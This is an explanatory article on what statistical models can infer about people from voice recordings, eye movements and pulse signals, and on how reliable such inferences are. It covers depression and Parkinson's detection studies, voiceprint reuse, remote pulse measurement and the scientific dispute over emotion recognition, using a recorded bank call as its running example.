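# What AI infers from voice, gaze and body signals, and how far consent and law can limit it

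## What is an incidental biometric signal, and how does a model draw an inference from it?

An incidental biometric signal is a measurable trace of a person's body or behaviour that a system captures while doing something else. For example, a meeting tool records voices to produce a transcript, a virtual-reality headset follows the wearer's eyes to steer a menu, and a watch measures the pulse to track fitness. A statistical model can use such traces to estimate things the person never supplied, such as their age, an illness, their mood or their name. The estimate is called an inference, and the characteristic being estimated is called an attribute.

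Whether a signal is incidental depends on what the person wanted from the system. In dictation, the voice is incidental because the person wants only the text, but a voice login needs the voice to identify them. A speech-processing textbook, Aalto University's *Security and privacy*, gives the example of a voice assistant that checks its user's voice for health problems, which is unrelated to the service the user wanted.

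The word "biometric" has a narrow and a wide sense. The vocabulary published by the standards body ISO (2021) reserves "biometrics" for the automated recognition of individuals, which would exclude a depression score. It also notes an older, wider sense, the measurement and statistical analysis of any biological data, which is the sense used in "incidental biometric signal". A think-tank paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* (2022), also takes the wider sense and gives the example of the polygraph, which uses blood pressure to judge whether someone is lying but could not be used to identify anyone. Statutes define the term in their own ways, and these differences have legal consequences.

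The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* distinguishes personal data that people volunteer, as when they fill in a form, from data that systems observe while the person plays a passive part, and from data that analysis derives from both. A table adapted from Abrams rates people's awareness as high for a form, but low for a face on a security camera or a calculated risk of disease. A phone call mixes all three kinds of data. The caller volunteers an account number and an explanation, but cannot do so without also revealing their voice. Few people seem to think about what their voice might reveal. In the survey behind *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, 42.5% of participants had never considered that someone might infer personal information from speech, and another 28.4% had rarely done so.

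### The bank call

Suppose a customer phones a bank about a late payment, and the bank records the call. Software can use the recording to recognise the caller, score how agitated they sound, and estimate the probability that they are depressed.

Much of this example already happens, though the depression estimate is hypothetical. Banks verify telephone customers by voice, and call centres use emotion recognition to advise staff during calls, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) over software that analysed customer calls. According to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the software picked out keywords and assessed the speaker's emotional state, and the bank used the results to prevent complaints and rate its staff. CMS adds that the bank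 stored the detected emotions with each call and that the software recommended which customers to contact first.

The three inferences belong to different tasks. Recognising the caller means comparing a voice with stored voiceprints, numerical representations from which software can recognise a speaker. The comparison may be with one record, to check whether the caller is the account holder, or with many, to find out who the caller is. Estimating agitation means inferring a passing state. The third task, sorting people by a lasting attribute such as age or accent, needs no stored record of the individual. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that describe speakers, also separates "static" traits (age, sex, accent, voice quality) from "dynamic" ones (emotion, fluency, expressiveness).

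Depression fits neither group well, since it can last for months and then lift. In *Manifestation of depression in speech...*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) examined repeated recordings from 65 people and found that changes in the severity of depression interfered with software's ability to recognise the speaker.

What really separates the tasks, I think many engineers would agree, is the truth against which anyone can check the answer.

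A caller's identity is a matter of fact. Age can be checked against a birth date, although Feng and colleagues argue that a voice supports only broad age bands (under 30, 30 to 60, over 60), because human listeners also judge age in intervals. Emotion has no such record, so researchers ask people to listen to clips and label what they hear. The main emotion dataset in *Vox-Profile* includes a category for clips on which the labellers did not agree. Labels for depression usually come from a questionnaire.

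### From sound to decision

Experiments by Dumpala and colleagues show the steps from a voice to an inference about the speaker. The first step is capturing speech, in this case 219 recorded interviews from a research collection called DAIC-WOZ. The researchers then removed the interviewer's speech and cut the rest into segments of five to six seconds.

Next, software turns each segment into numbers. It can compute features that experts designed, such as measures of pitch, loudness and rhythm. One standard toolkit computes 384 of these features per segment. Alternatively, a neural network can turn the segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices, although the individual numbers have no plain meaning.

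A predictor then learns to connect those numbers with labels. Each interviewee had filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, and the researchers counted a score of 10 or more as depressed. They gave every five-second segment the label of the whole interview, regardless of how the person sounded in that segment. The predictor therefore learns which side of a questionnaire cut-off a person falls on, which is close to a diagnosis but not the same. For a second collection of recordings, the team used a different scale, with a cut-off that clinicians use to mark remission, so "depressed" has a slightly different meaning in each collection.

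For a new speaker, the predictor returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Dumpala and colleagues classified each segment of speech this way and took the majority result. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A bank that wants to miss few depressed callers sets a low threshold, which also flags many callers who aren't depressed. The bank must then decide how to act, since the same flag could lead to a gentler script, a payment holiday or a refused overdraft.

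### One embedding, many predictors

The embedding step matters most for privacy. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) used a network built to tell speakers apart, which reduces an utterance to 192 numbers. Without changing the network, they trained four small classifiers on its output, using YouTube recordings of celebrities. The table compares the classifiers' share of correct answers on speakers outside the training set with that of random guesses based on how common each answer is.

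| Attribute | Random guesser | One utterance | Many utterances per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Age (three bands) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Accent | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Profession | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Age predictions from a single utterance are only five points better than guessing. Predicting profession from a voice at all is surprising, and some of the accuracy may come from the recording setting, since athletes and politicians tend to give interviews in different places.

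The network represents these attributes even though nobody trained it to, because separating thousands of speakers requires preserving whatever makes voices differ, and voices differ partly by sex, age and origin. Models with more general training preserve even more. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models that had learned from unlabelled audio. Simple classifiers on the internal layers of one of them, WavLM-Large, recovered the speaker in 99.5% of test clips, gender in 99.5% and emotion in 94.0%. The emotion figure is weaker than it looks, because the test set had only 200 clips and at least 84% of the whole corpus is labelled "neutral", so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would already do well on a similar mix.

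Depression shows the same pattern, but with lower accuracy. Dumpala and colleagues used speaker embeddings from networks that had received no diagnostic information. On the interviews, these embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 63%, compared with 56% for the standard acoustic features and 66% for the two combined. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of depressed and healthy people classified correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

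The bank can therefore use the voiceprints it keeps for logins to predict other things about its customers. Years later, someone with labelled recordings from elsewhere could train a depression classifier and run it on the stored voiceprints, without needing another call or asking the customer anything. Deleting the audio would not prevent this if the voiceprints remain.

The overlap between identity and illness in the voice also misleads researchers. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the same depression detectors twice on equal amounts of speech from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The first training set included other segments from the 38 people in the test, and the second included none of their speech. One detector's accuracy fell from 97.65% with familiar speakers to 58.74% with new ones. When the speakers were familiar, the model could recognise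 a voice and repeat the label attached to it in training. The best detector reached 70.31% on new speakers. An accuracy figure for a voice test is therefore worth little unless the reader knows whether the test speakers were also in the training data.

### The same problem in the eyes

*Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) lists what researchers have inferred from speech, including intoxication and socioeconomic status, and a companion catalogue from the same year does the same for gaze. An eye tracker records where the eyes rest, how fast they jump, how often they blink and how wide the pupils are, and many trackers also film the iris. The gaze catalogue reports that researchers have used these measurements to infer identity, age, gender, cultural background, personality, skill at chess or surgery, sexual interest, sleepiness, drug use and many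 illnesses, including Parkinson's disease and depression. People can do little to withhold this information, because pupils widen and eyes flicker without conscious effort.

The catalogue lists results reported in studies and patents, not the performance of products. Many of the methods had been tested only in laboratories, and some entries rest on average differences between groups, which may be far too small to classify an individual. The signal is also ambiguous, because a pupil may widen from pain, interest, arousal, a noise or a change in the light. So although the list is good evidence that gaze carries many kinds of information, it is poor evidence that a given headset can extract any particular kind.

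### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

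Speaker recognition has its own summary measure, the equal error rate. Researchers adjust the threshold until the system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects the right person, then report that rate; lower is better. Rahman and colleagues could not use this measure when they tried to re-identify speakers by exact matches of gender, age, accent and profession, because a profile either matched or did not, so there was no threshold to adjust.

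A bank employee looking at a flagged caller also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is. Suppose 5% of 100,000 callers are depressed, which is about the World Health Organization's global figure as cited by Dumpala and colleagues. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%, invented values that together are somewhat better than what Dumpala and colleagues achieved.

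| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Not depressed | 23,750 | 71,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 27,250 | 72,750 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 3,500 / 27,250, or 12.8%. About seven in eight flags are wrong because there are so many healthy callers that the quarter wrongly flagged far outnumber the depressed callers. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, where about 30% of participants counted as depressed, the same test would have a positive predictive value of about 55%. The same model can therefore look acceptable in a study and fail on a bank's customers.

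The flag may still be useful to the bank. A flagged caller is more than twice as likely to be depressed as the average caller, and a lender sorting thousands of accounts may find this good enough, since mistakes harm the customer more than the lender.

A wrong inference can do as much harm as a correct one. The Tony Blair Institute discusses a Stanford paper that claimed to detect sexual orientation from faces, with 81% accuracy for men and 74% for women. The institute suspects that the system had picked up stereotyped looks, and warns that such tools could wrongly label people as gay. Someone whom a hostile family or police force believes to be gay is in danger whether or not the belief is true. In the bank call example, the 3,500 correct flags reveal an illness that the callers had not mentioned, and the 23,750 false ones attribute it to people who do not have it. A customer who loses an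 overdraft because of a false flag has no reason to suspect the recording, so they won't know to dispute the flag.

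## How well can a person's health be inferred from voice, eyes and body signals?

An illness can leave a trace in a recording, even one from a non-medical device, when it changes the muscles, nerves or blood vessels that produce the signal. *Deducing health cues from biometric data* (Ross, Banerjee and Chowdhury, 2022) reviews what faces, eyes, voices and walking styles reveal about health, since recognition systems collect the same kinds of data. A face picture taken for a login also shows how full the face is, which tracks body weight. In a study of 9,181 people, one model in the review estimated body mass index with an average error of about 3 points, which is imprecise given that the "overweight" band is 5 points wide. Another team looked for signs of poor mental health in pictures that smartphones take when their owners log in.

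Illness can also interfere with face and iris recognition. According to Ross and colleagues, commercial face recognition became much less accurate on people addicted to methamphetamine, cocaine, heroin or crack, and iris recognition did worse on eyes with disorders that visibly change the iris. If a system starts failing to recognise a regular user, the failures may therefore be a weak sign of a change in that person's health, though a dirty lens could also cause them.

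Many of the accuracy figures in the review are weak evidence. The stress detector's study had 24 participants and the apathy detector's had 45. DeepGestalt suggests genetic syndromes from a photograph, and its headline accuracy of 91% is the share of cases in which the right syndrome was among its ten best guesses. Parkinson's disease and depression have a much larger literature, so it is easier to test how well the inference works for them.

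### Parkinson's disease in the voice

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, which makes movement slow, stiff and shaky. It also affects speech, because the muscles of the chest, larynx and tongue lose range of motion. The voice tends to become quieter, flatter and breathier, consonants blur, and a long "aah" wavers. Software can measure the wavering as small differences in length and loudness between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next.

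Studies that detect Parkinson's disease from voice report high accuracy, but they measure agreement with the dataset's labels for who has the disease, and those labels can be wrong. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) assessed 264 studies, 44 of them on voice. The median accuracy of the best model in each voice study was 95%, and four studies reported 100%. By the figures the review cites, however, specialists diagnose the disease correctly in only about 80–84% of cases, and models trained on doctors' diagnoses reproduce their mistakes. Of the 264 studies, 61% did not state how the labels were determined.

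Much of this success comes from a few small collections of recordings. In a 2025 review, *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease*, 28 of 47 voice papers used the same Oxford dataset of 31 people, 23 of them patients. A program that called everybody ill would be right about 74% of those people. The review also found that the same speech samples often appeared in both the training and test data. Even putting different samples from the same person in both sets can inflate the result, as Yeh and colleagues showed with depression.

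A model can also separate patients from healthy volunteers by their recording equipment, for example if patients speak into a clinic's microphone and volunteers into their own phones. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, a review of 69 studies, lists equipment, language and the mix of participants among the things a model may learn instead of the disease.

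Even when researchers record everyone with the same equipment, patients and healthy volunteers can differ in ways other than disease. *A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (2026) used recordings made in a hospital room with one model of tablet, about 30 cm from the mouth. But 68 of the 121 patients were men, compared with 32 of the 82 healthy volunteers. Labelling every man a patient and every woman healthy would give a balanced accuracy of about 59% on this group without detecting any disease. Studies need to account for sex and age because both affect the voice. The review of 69 studies describes a team that improved accuracy by 9.5% by adjusting for both.

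To find out whether a model has learned a shortcut, researchers need to test it on people from a different hospital, dataset or country, which is called external validation. Setting aside part of the original data is not enough, because the held-out people were recruited in the same way and recorded with the same microphones. Only 20 of the 264 studies that Pinto Neto and Pinho assessed had used external validation, five of them on voice. One voice model's area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.98 on its own data and 0.78 on another collection. Across all types of signal, ten studies allowed a direct comparison between original and external data, and performance was lower on the external data in eight of them.

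Researchers can mistake noise for progress when they test a system on a single collection of recordings. *On the Suitability of Data Augmentation Techniques to Improve Parkinson’s Disease Detection* (2026) reports that adding altered copies of recordings to the training data, a common technique when data are scarce, raised accuracy from 81% to 84% in repeated tests within one collection. None of the ways of altering recordings helped on 40 speakers from outside that collection. The system trained without altered copies reached up to 80% on those speakers, close to its earlier 81%, so a modest result can hold up on new data.

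*Physiological classification of Parkinson's disease severity using multimodal speech biomarkers* (2026) tested whether what a speech model had learned from sorting speech into five grades of severity could also separate patients from healthy speakers. The model reached 92.3% on this task in a second public collection. This is encouraging for the method, but the task is easier than running a finished screening tool unchanged on new people.

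I would take a realistic figure from PARK, a website that screens for Parkinson's disease through a webcam. Users copy a smile, tap their fingers and read a sentence aloud. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (2026) draws on 1,865 people, 670 of them with the disease, and includes two external test sets. PARK was about 80% accurate on every test set. It identified 83–87% of people with Parkinson's (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 71–78% of those without it (specificity). *Remote AI Screening for Parkinson's Disease*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the three test sets included 389 people in total. PARK uses facial and finger movements as well as voice, and its users perform the tasks deliberately, so screening from a recording of ordinary conversation would probably be less accurate.

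### Depression in the voice

Depression affects speech less directly. People in a depressive episode tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer. Being tired, speaking a second language or discussing a difficult topic can have the same effect.

The largest published test of a commercial tool is from Kintsugi, a Californian company. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) asked people to answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds and to fill in the PHQ-9, which adds one question to the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire and uses the same cut-off of 10. The paper appeared in a family-medicine journal and presents the tool as an aid for family doctors, but the participants were recruited through Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and Craigslist. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained after the team removed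 those who were ineligible or had unusable audio. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it.

The team trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456. The model correctly identified 71.3% of the people who were depressed according to the questionnaire, and 73.5% of those who were not. These figures exclude 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the tool gave no result and recommended further evaluation. With them included, roughly 58% of the test group got a result that matched their questionnaire.

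| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a verdict | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

The tool missed about four in ten depressed men. One possible cause is that men made up only 27% of the training data. The paper also suggests that, because depression is less common in men, a model may learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of health. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the tool was more likely to clear men than women, whether or not they were depressed.

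Just over 45% of participants scored above the cut-off, whereas the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States is 8.6%. At that prevalence, and with the same error rates, only about one in five positive results would be correct. The test and training groups also came from the same recruitment drive, so the test was not an external validation.

A study of insurance calls comes much closer to the bank's situation. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used 2,007 recorded conversations between members of an American health plan and its case managers, who help members organise their care. In each call the case manager asked the PHQ-9 questions, and the answers supplied the label. The team masked that part of the recording and had a model predict the score, excluding the question about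 suicide, from the rest. The model had one part for the sound and one for a transcript.

On 671 calls whose scores the developers had not seen, the area under the curve was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72% at the usual cut-off. The average error was about 4 points on a 24-point scale. No caller appeared in both the training and the test data, which avoids the most common flaw in this field.

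The result still overstates the model's performance a little. About 84% of the test calls were with mental-health case managers, so many callers were probably talking about how they felt, which would show in the transcript. The masking was also imperfect because, according to the paper, errors in separating the two speakers affected the removal of the questionnaire. Traces of the answers may therefore have remained.

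The paper's claim that the model works equally well for all groups is also hard to accept as it stands. It reports an area under the curve of exactly 0.81 for every age group, both sexes and every level of social disadvantage, including one group of 51 people. Results for groups that small should differ by chance alone, and it looks as if the overall figure has been repeated. In the same tables, however, the agreement between predicted and actual scores falls steadily from 0.61 among the least disadvantaged callers to 0.44 among the most disadvantaged. A bank phoning people about late payments would reach many people in the most disadvantaged group.

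Several teams have reported similar results for detecting depression. Dumpala and colleagues reached 66% with new speakers, Yeh and colleagues 70%, and the two commercial tools about 72%, although the measures differ slightly. Part of the limit comes from the PHQ-9, the questionnaire used to label the data. Mazur and colleagues put its sensitivity and specificity at 88%, so even a model that reproduced its results perfectly would sometimes be wrong about depression.

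### What happened to Kintsugi

Kintsugi wanted permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its tool as a medical device. It also ran a trial comparing the tool with structured interviews by clinicians, which are a better reference than a questionnaire. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides on the FDA's website, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, mentions the trial and accepts that the tool might give no answer in 35% of cases, but does not report the sensitivity or specificity it achieved.

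Kintsugi announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory (2026). Chang's farewell letter, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, put the cost of the work at $30 million and said the company had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". That wording could suggest that the FDA had cleared the tool, which it had not. In *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, Robert Hart (2026) of The Verge reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission, after delays that included government shutdowns. He does not report a refusal, so the closure is poor evidence that the tool failed, and it leaves no official answer on whether the tool worked.

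Kintsugi then gave most of its technology away. The documentation for the released model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, shows how to score a sound file with a few lines of code. The model works best with at least 30 seconds of speech, handles only English, and may do worse on noisy recordings. According to *dam-dataset*, its training and test data came from about 35,000 people talking about everyday subjects such as a favourite hobby, so the model is meant to work on speech unrelated to mental health.

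The developers state that the model ignores what people say and uses only how they say it. I doubt the separation is that clean, because they built the model on Whisper, which OpenAI originally trained to transcribe speech.

### The eyes

The eyes can reveal illness through their appearance or their movement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The review by Ross and colleagues mostly covers appearance. In one study, software detected tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, an early sign of diabetic eye disease, with a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 88.4%. Those figures were calculated per bulge, not per patient, and the software needs a photograph of the back of the eye. The glaucoma study used a clinical scanner that captures images beneath the surface. A headset camera pointed at the pupil does not capture either kind of image.

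A headset records how the eyes move. They jump from one point to the next, and Parkinson's disease damages some of the brain circuits that start these jumps and set their size. Patients' eyes tend to fall short of a target and then correct with further small jumps. Dementia more often affects the ability to suppress a jump. In a common test, a light appears on one side and the person must look to the other; people with dementia look at the light more often than people without it. Research on autism usually measures instead how long a child looks at faces compared with objects.

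All of these tests depend on the researcher knowing what was on the screen and what the person was trying to do. Someone who looks away from a face in a game may be shy, bored or reacting to an attack in the game. However, a headset maker controls everything the wearer sees, so it could build the light test into a game. A target would flash at the edge of the view and the player would have to look the other way, with no reason to think this was a neurological examination.

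### A pulse from the wrist or from a video

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the skin, and blood absorbs light, especially green light. A fitness watch shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which dips with every beat. This technique is called photoplethysmography. The spacing of the dips matters as much as their number, because the intervals become irregular in atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Some watches can also take an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity and can confirm the rhythm more directly.

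An irregular rhythm is a fault in the heart itself, so heart signals can show it directly. Stress and depression are harder to infer because they affect the pulse through the nerves that speed up and slow down the heart, as do coffee, exercise, fever and bad sleep. Claims about the brain are weaker still. Pinto Neto and Pinho found 16 studies that looked for Parkinson's disease with watches, motion sensors or simple electrocardiograms outside the usual walking tests. The median accuracy was 91.2%, but most of the studies used small private groups of patients and none had external validation.

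Remote photoplethysmography does the same job as the watch without touching the skin. An ordinary camera films a face, and software looks for a colour change too small for people to see. A simple model of the brightness in one colour channel at time t is

C(t) = L(t) × [s(t) + d + p·b(t)]

where L is the strength of the light, s is the shine from the skin's surface, d is the steady colour of the skin, b is the blood pulse, and p is how strongly the pulse affects that colour. The software has to recover b from C.

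The software first finds the face and averages the colour over thousands of pixels on the forehead and cheeks, which cancels much of the camera's random noise. Then it compares colour channels. The light L multiplies red and green alike, so dividing one by the other removes it, provided the shine is small and the light's colour stays constant. The pulse signal remains because p is larger for green than for red. Finally, it keeps only rhythms between about 0.7 and 4 cycles per second (42 to 240 beats a minute) and picks the strongest. A peak at 1.2 cycles per second means 72 beats a minute. With a ten-second clip, neighbouring peaks are 0.1 cycles per second apart, or 6 beats a minute. Longer clips give finer readings unless the heart rate changes during the recording.

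The formula also explains the failures. A television in a dark room changes both the strength and the colour of the light, so the division no longer removes the change. Movement changes s, the shine, which does not cancel either. People also nod or walk at one or two cycles per second, where the software expects a pulse. Video compression is a separate problem because it saves space by discarding the kind of faint colour change that carries the signal.

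Skin tone affects how easily a camera can detect a pulse because melanin lies above the blood vessels and absorbs light both entering and leaving the skin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the green channel reads 150 on a light face and varies by 0.5% with the pulse, a change of 0.75. On a dark face in the same room, it might read 60 and vary by 0.3%, a change of 0.18. The camera's noise does not fall by the same proportion, so the pulse is harder to detect. Brighter light and longer clips help, but a system tuned on pale faces under studio lamps may fail for many of the people it is later used on.

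Even a perfect camera reading gives only a pulse. Inferring an illness from that pulse is a separate step, with all the problems of the watch and a noisier signal. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second also has 33 milliseconds between frames, which is coarse for measuring small differences between heartbeats. If our bank moved its late-payment conversations to video, it could probably estimate some customers' heart rates, but a fast pulse would probably reflect nervousness about owing money rather than illness.

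### In the clinic, in an app, or behind the call

A 72% test can be useful to a doctor because the patient knows about it, a clinician can ask further questions, and a wrong flag leads only to a conversation. Mazur and colleagues intend their tool for this role and state that it should not diagnose or screen anyone by itself. Regulators have approved few such tools so far. The FDA says that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it has authorised is for mental health. However, Adam Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page from an app company, points out that the FDA's own list includes six aids for diagnosing autism.

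Even in a medical setting, patients may not know that software is listening to them. In the FDA slides, Chang describes software that listens in the background of a telehealth visit or care-management call and alerts the clinician, and calls it "invisible to the patient". Chang mentions no step in the slides for telling the patient.

People who use a wellness product usually know that it measures something, but they have less protection against a bad result. A company that promises better sleep or lower stress, and avoids naming a disease, can often sell its product without the evidence a medical device needs. Companies also sell products with bolder promises. More than 80 schools in Cincinnati used an app from Clarigent Health to judge pupils' risk of suicide from counselling sessions, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts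 down website*. On its website, the company promised to "measure your mental health in five minutes". The app transcribed the sessions, so it could use pupils' words as well as their voices.

Covert use is the hardest to document because the people affected see no sign of it. The insurance study shows that the practical obstacles to it are small. The callers had agreed to be recorded "for quality and training purposes", the same wording that almost every bank plays at the start of a call. The insurer later passed the recordings to a company that scored them for depression. This was research on old calls with identifying details removed, and the callers had already answered a depression questionnaire aloud, so it was very different from secretly blacklisting people.

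I know of no confirmed case in which a bank, employer or insurer secretly estimated people's health from their voices and acted on the result. Budapest Bank did something similar when it scored emotions, but it did not try to diagnose anyone. Hart raises the worry that employers and insurers could misuse Kintsugi's model now that it is public. Chang replied that the organisations with most to gain from abuse also face the highest barriers to it, and that "the more realistic risk is underuse, not misuse". Those barriers would have to be legal or reputational, because the model is now free to download.

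## Can a model tell what a person feels?

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A product may return only the word "angry", which could mean four different things.

Suppose the customer in the bank call raises their voice about a late fee. The raised voice is an expression, which a microphone can record. Their heart may also beat faster and their palms sweat, which is bodily arousal. Someone who hears the recording might call the customer angry, which is an observer's label. But the customer might say they are frightened of losing their home, and such a self-report is usually the best evidence of what a person feels.

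Voice and body signals often match what a person feels, but a call-centre worker can sound cheerful while furious, and a customer's heart may be racing because they ran upstairs to reach the phone. The field takes its name from *Affective Computing*, a book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She told IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, that her group does not detect feelings: "We are detecting signals that might be modulated by the underlying emotion."

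### What the labels record

A model learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, so it matters who supplied them. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compiles 35 collections of emotional speech and notes the source of the labels in each. In 24, the labels record only the emotion an actor meant to express. Nine have only the emotion listeners perceived, and two have both. The actors' collections are mostly small, and the nine with only listeners' labels account for about three-quarters of the 714 hours of speech. The paper's label categories do not include what speakers said they felt.

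Researchers often describe their goals as if the labels recorded feelings. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on emotion in speech. Sixteen gave healthcare as a reason for the work. Healthcare uses require knowing the speaker's real state, but 11 of the 16 papers tested their models almost entirely on acted speech. The most popular dataset, IEMOCAP, consists of conversations between actors, and 41% of the 88 papers used it.

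*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether a model trained on listeners' labels could predict speakers' own reports. It used 273 unacted monologues. After each one, the speaker rated how calm or excited they felt (activation, also called arousal) and how negative or positive they felt (valence). Listeners rated the same recordings. The table gives the agreement between ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

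| | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners and speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Audio model and listeners | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Audio model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The model had learned to judge excitement roughly as listeners do, but its estimates were almost unrelated to how excited the speakers said they were, and the listeners' judgments were no closer. Each rating covered about two minutes of speech, which may have hidden brief periods of agreement. Agreement was much higher on the IEMOCAP dataset, at 0.53 for activation, but its speakers were actors who rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they judged themselves partly as an observer would.

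Valence, or how good or bad a person feels, was easier to predict when the speaker was talking about something that mattered to them. On the passages that a language model rated as most significant to the speaker, agreement reached 0.8 for a model that read the transcript.

Customers and outside observers also disagree about the emotions in written messages. In the customer-service chats in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), customers labelled their own emotions and observers labelled them separately. Of all the messages that either the customer labelled annoyed or an observer labelled neutral, 11.7% had both labels.

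Test sets can hide such disagreement by excluding ambiguous speech, which a system used on a bank's calls would still have to handle. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the organisers of a contest on natural speech left out of the test any clip whose labellers could not agree on one emotion.

### The dispute over expressions

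Many products are based on the basic-emotion view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made popular. It holds that a few emotions, such as anger and fear, each have a typical expression that evolved as a signal and that people everywhere share. Anger's is lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Supporters accept that angry people often don't look like this, and attribute the variation to social rules about showing feelings, deliberate self-control and cultural "dialects" of expression. They still consider the typical expression a sound basis for identifying the emotion.

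*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence and rejected that conclusion. It examined how reliably an emotion produces its expected expression and how specific that expression is to the emotion, much as one would evaluate a medical test. One analysis it cites combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional events, and the rate for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%.

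In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Lisa Feldman Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. She later told IEEE EMBS that a recent analysis put the figure at about 35%. Both figures are above chance, but software that relied on scowls would miss most anger. It would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they concentrate, hear a bad pun or have gas. Nobody knows how many, since most studies did not record how often the expression appeared without the emotion.

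The evidence that expressions are universal also depends on how researchers question participants. In the 1960s Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and used his knowledge of each situation to match their faces to emotions. Other researchers showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who live in the same country, and the islanders named the expected emotions no more often than chance. People agree much more when they choose from a short list of emotion words. In another study, which gave no list, 65% of the Hadza participants called a scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for frowning and gasping faces.

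The review covers faces, so its percentages cannot be applied to voices. Its evidence also relies on indirect measures of emotion. No instrument detects anger directly, so researchers had to infer it from self-reports, observers' judgments or the situation, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. Supporters of the basic-emotion view could therefore attribute some of the weak results to poor measures of emotion. But companies selling emotion recognition have no better measure, so the same uncertainty affects their accuracy claims.

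### Do voice, context and combined signals do better?

Defenders of the technology argue that a system should not depend on a single scowl, and could combine the face with the voice, the words, the situation and the person's past behaviour. Barrett accepts this in principle, but says the system would have to measure what happens inside the body, and perhaps the brain, and learn each person's expressions over time. A bank gets far less information than that from one call.

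The test closest to the bank's situation is *Does the Voice Matter?* by Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ufonia, a London company. They used calls in which an automated agent follows up with eye patients. Three people labelled 150 patient turns as frustrated or not. The team then tested three audio language models (general-purpose language models that accept sound) on these turns and on 150 turns of similar length from IEMOCAP's actors. The models were about 8 percentage points less accurate on the real calls, but there were only six calls, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. Telephone sound quality did not explain the gap.

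Real patients also say very little. About 59% of their turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in the full acted collection. Two patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but the labellers judged only one of them frustrated, a difference that a transcript cannot show. In a larger set of 30 calls, five models working from transcripts each identified only three or four of 39 frustrated one-word answers.

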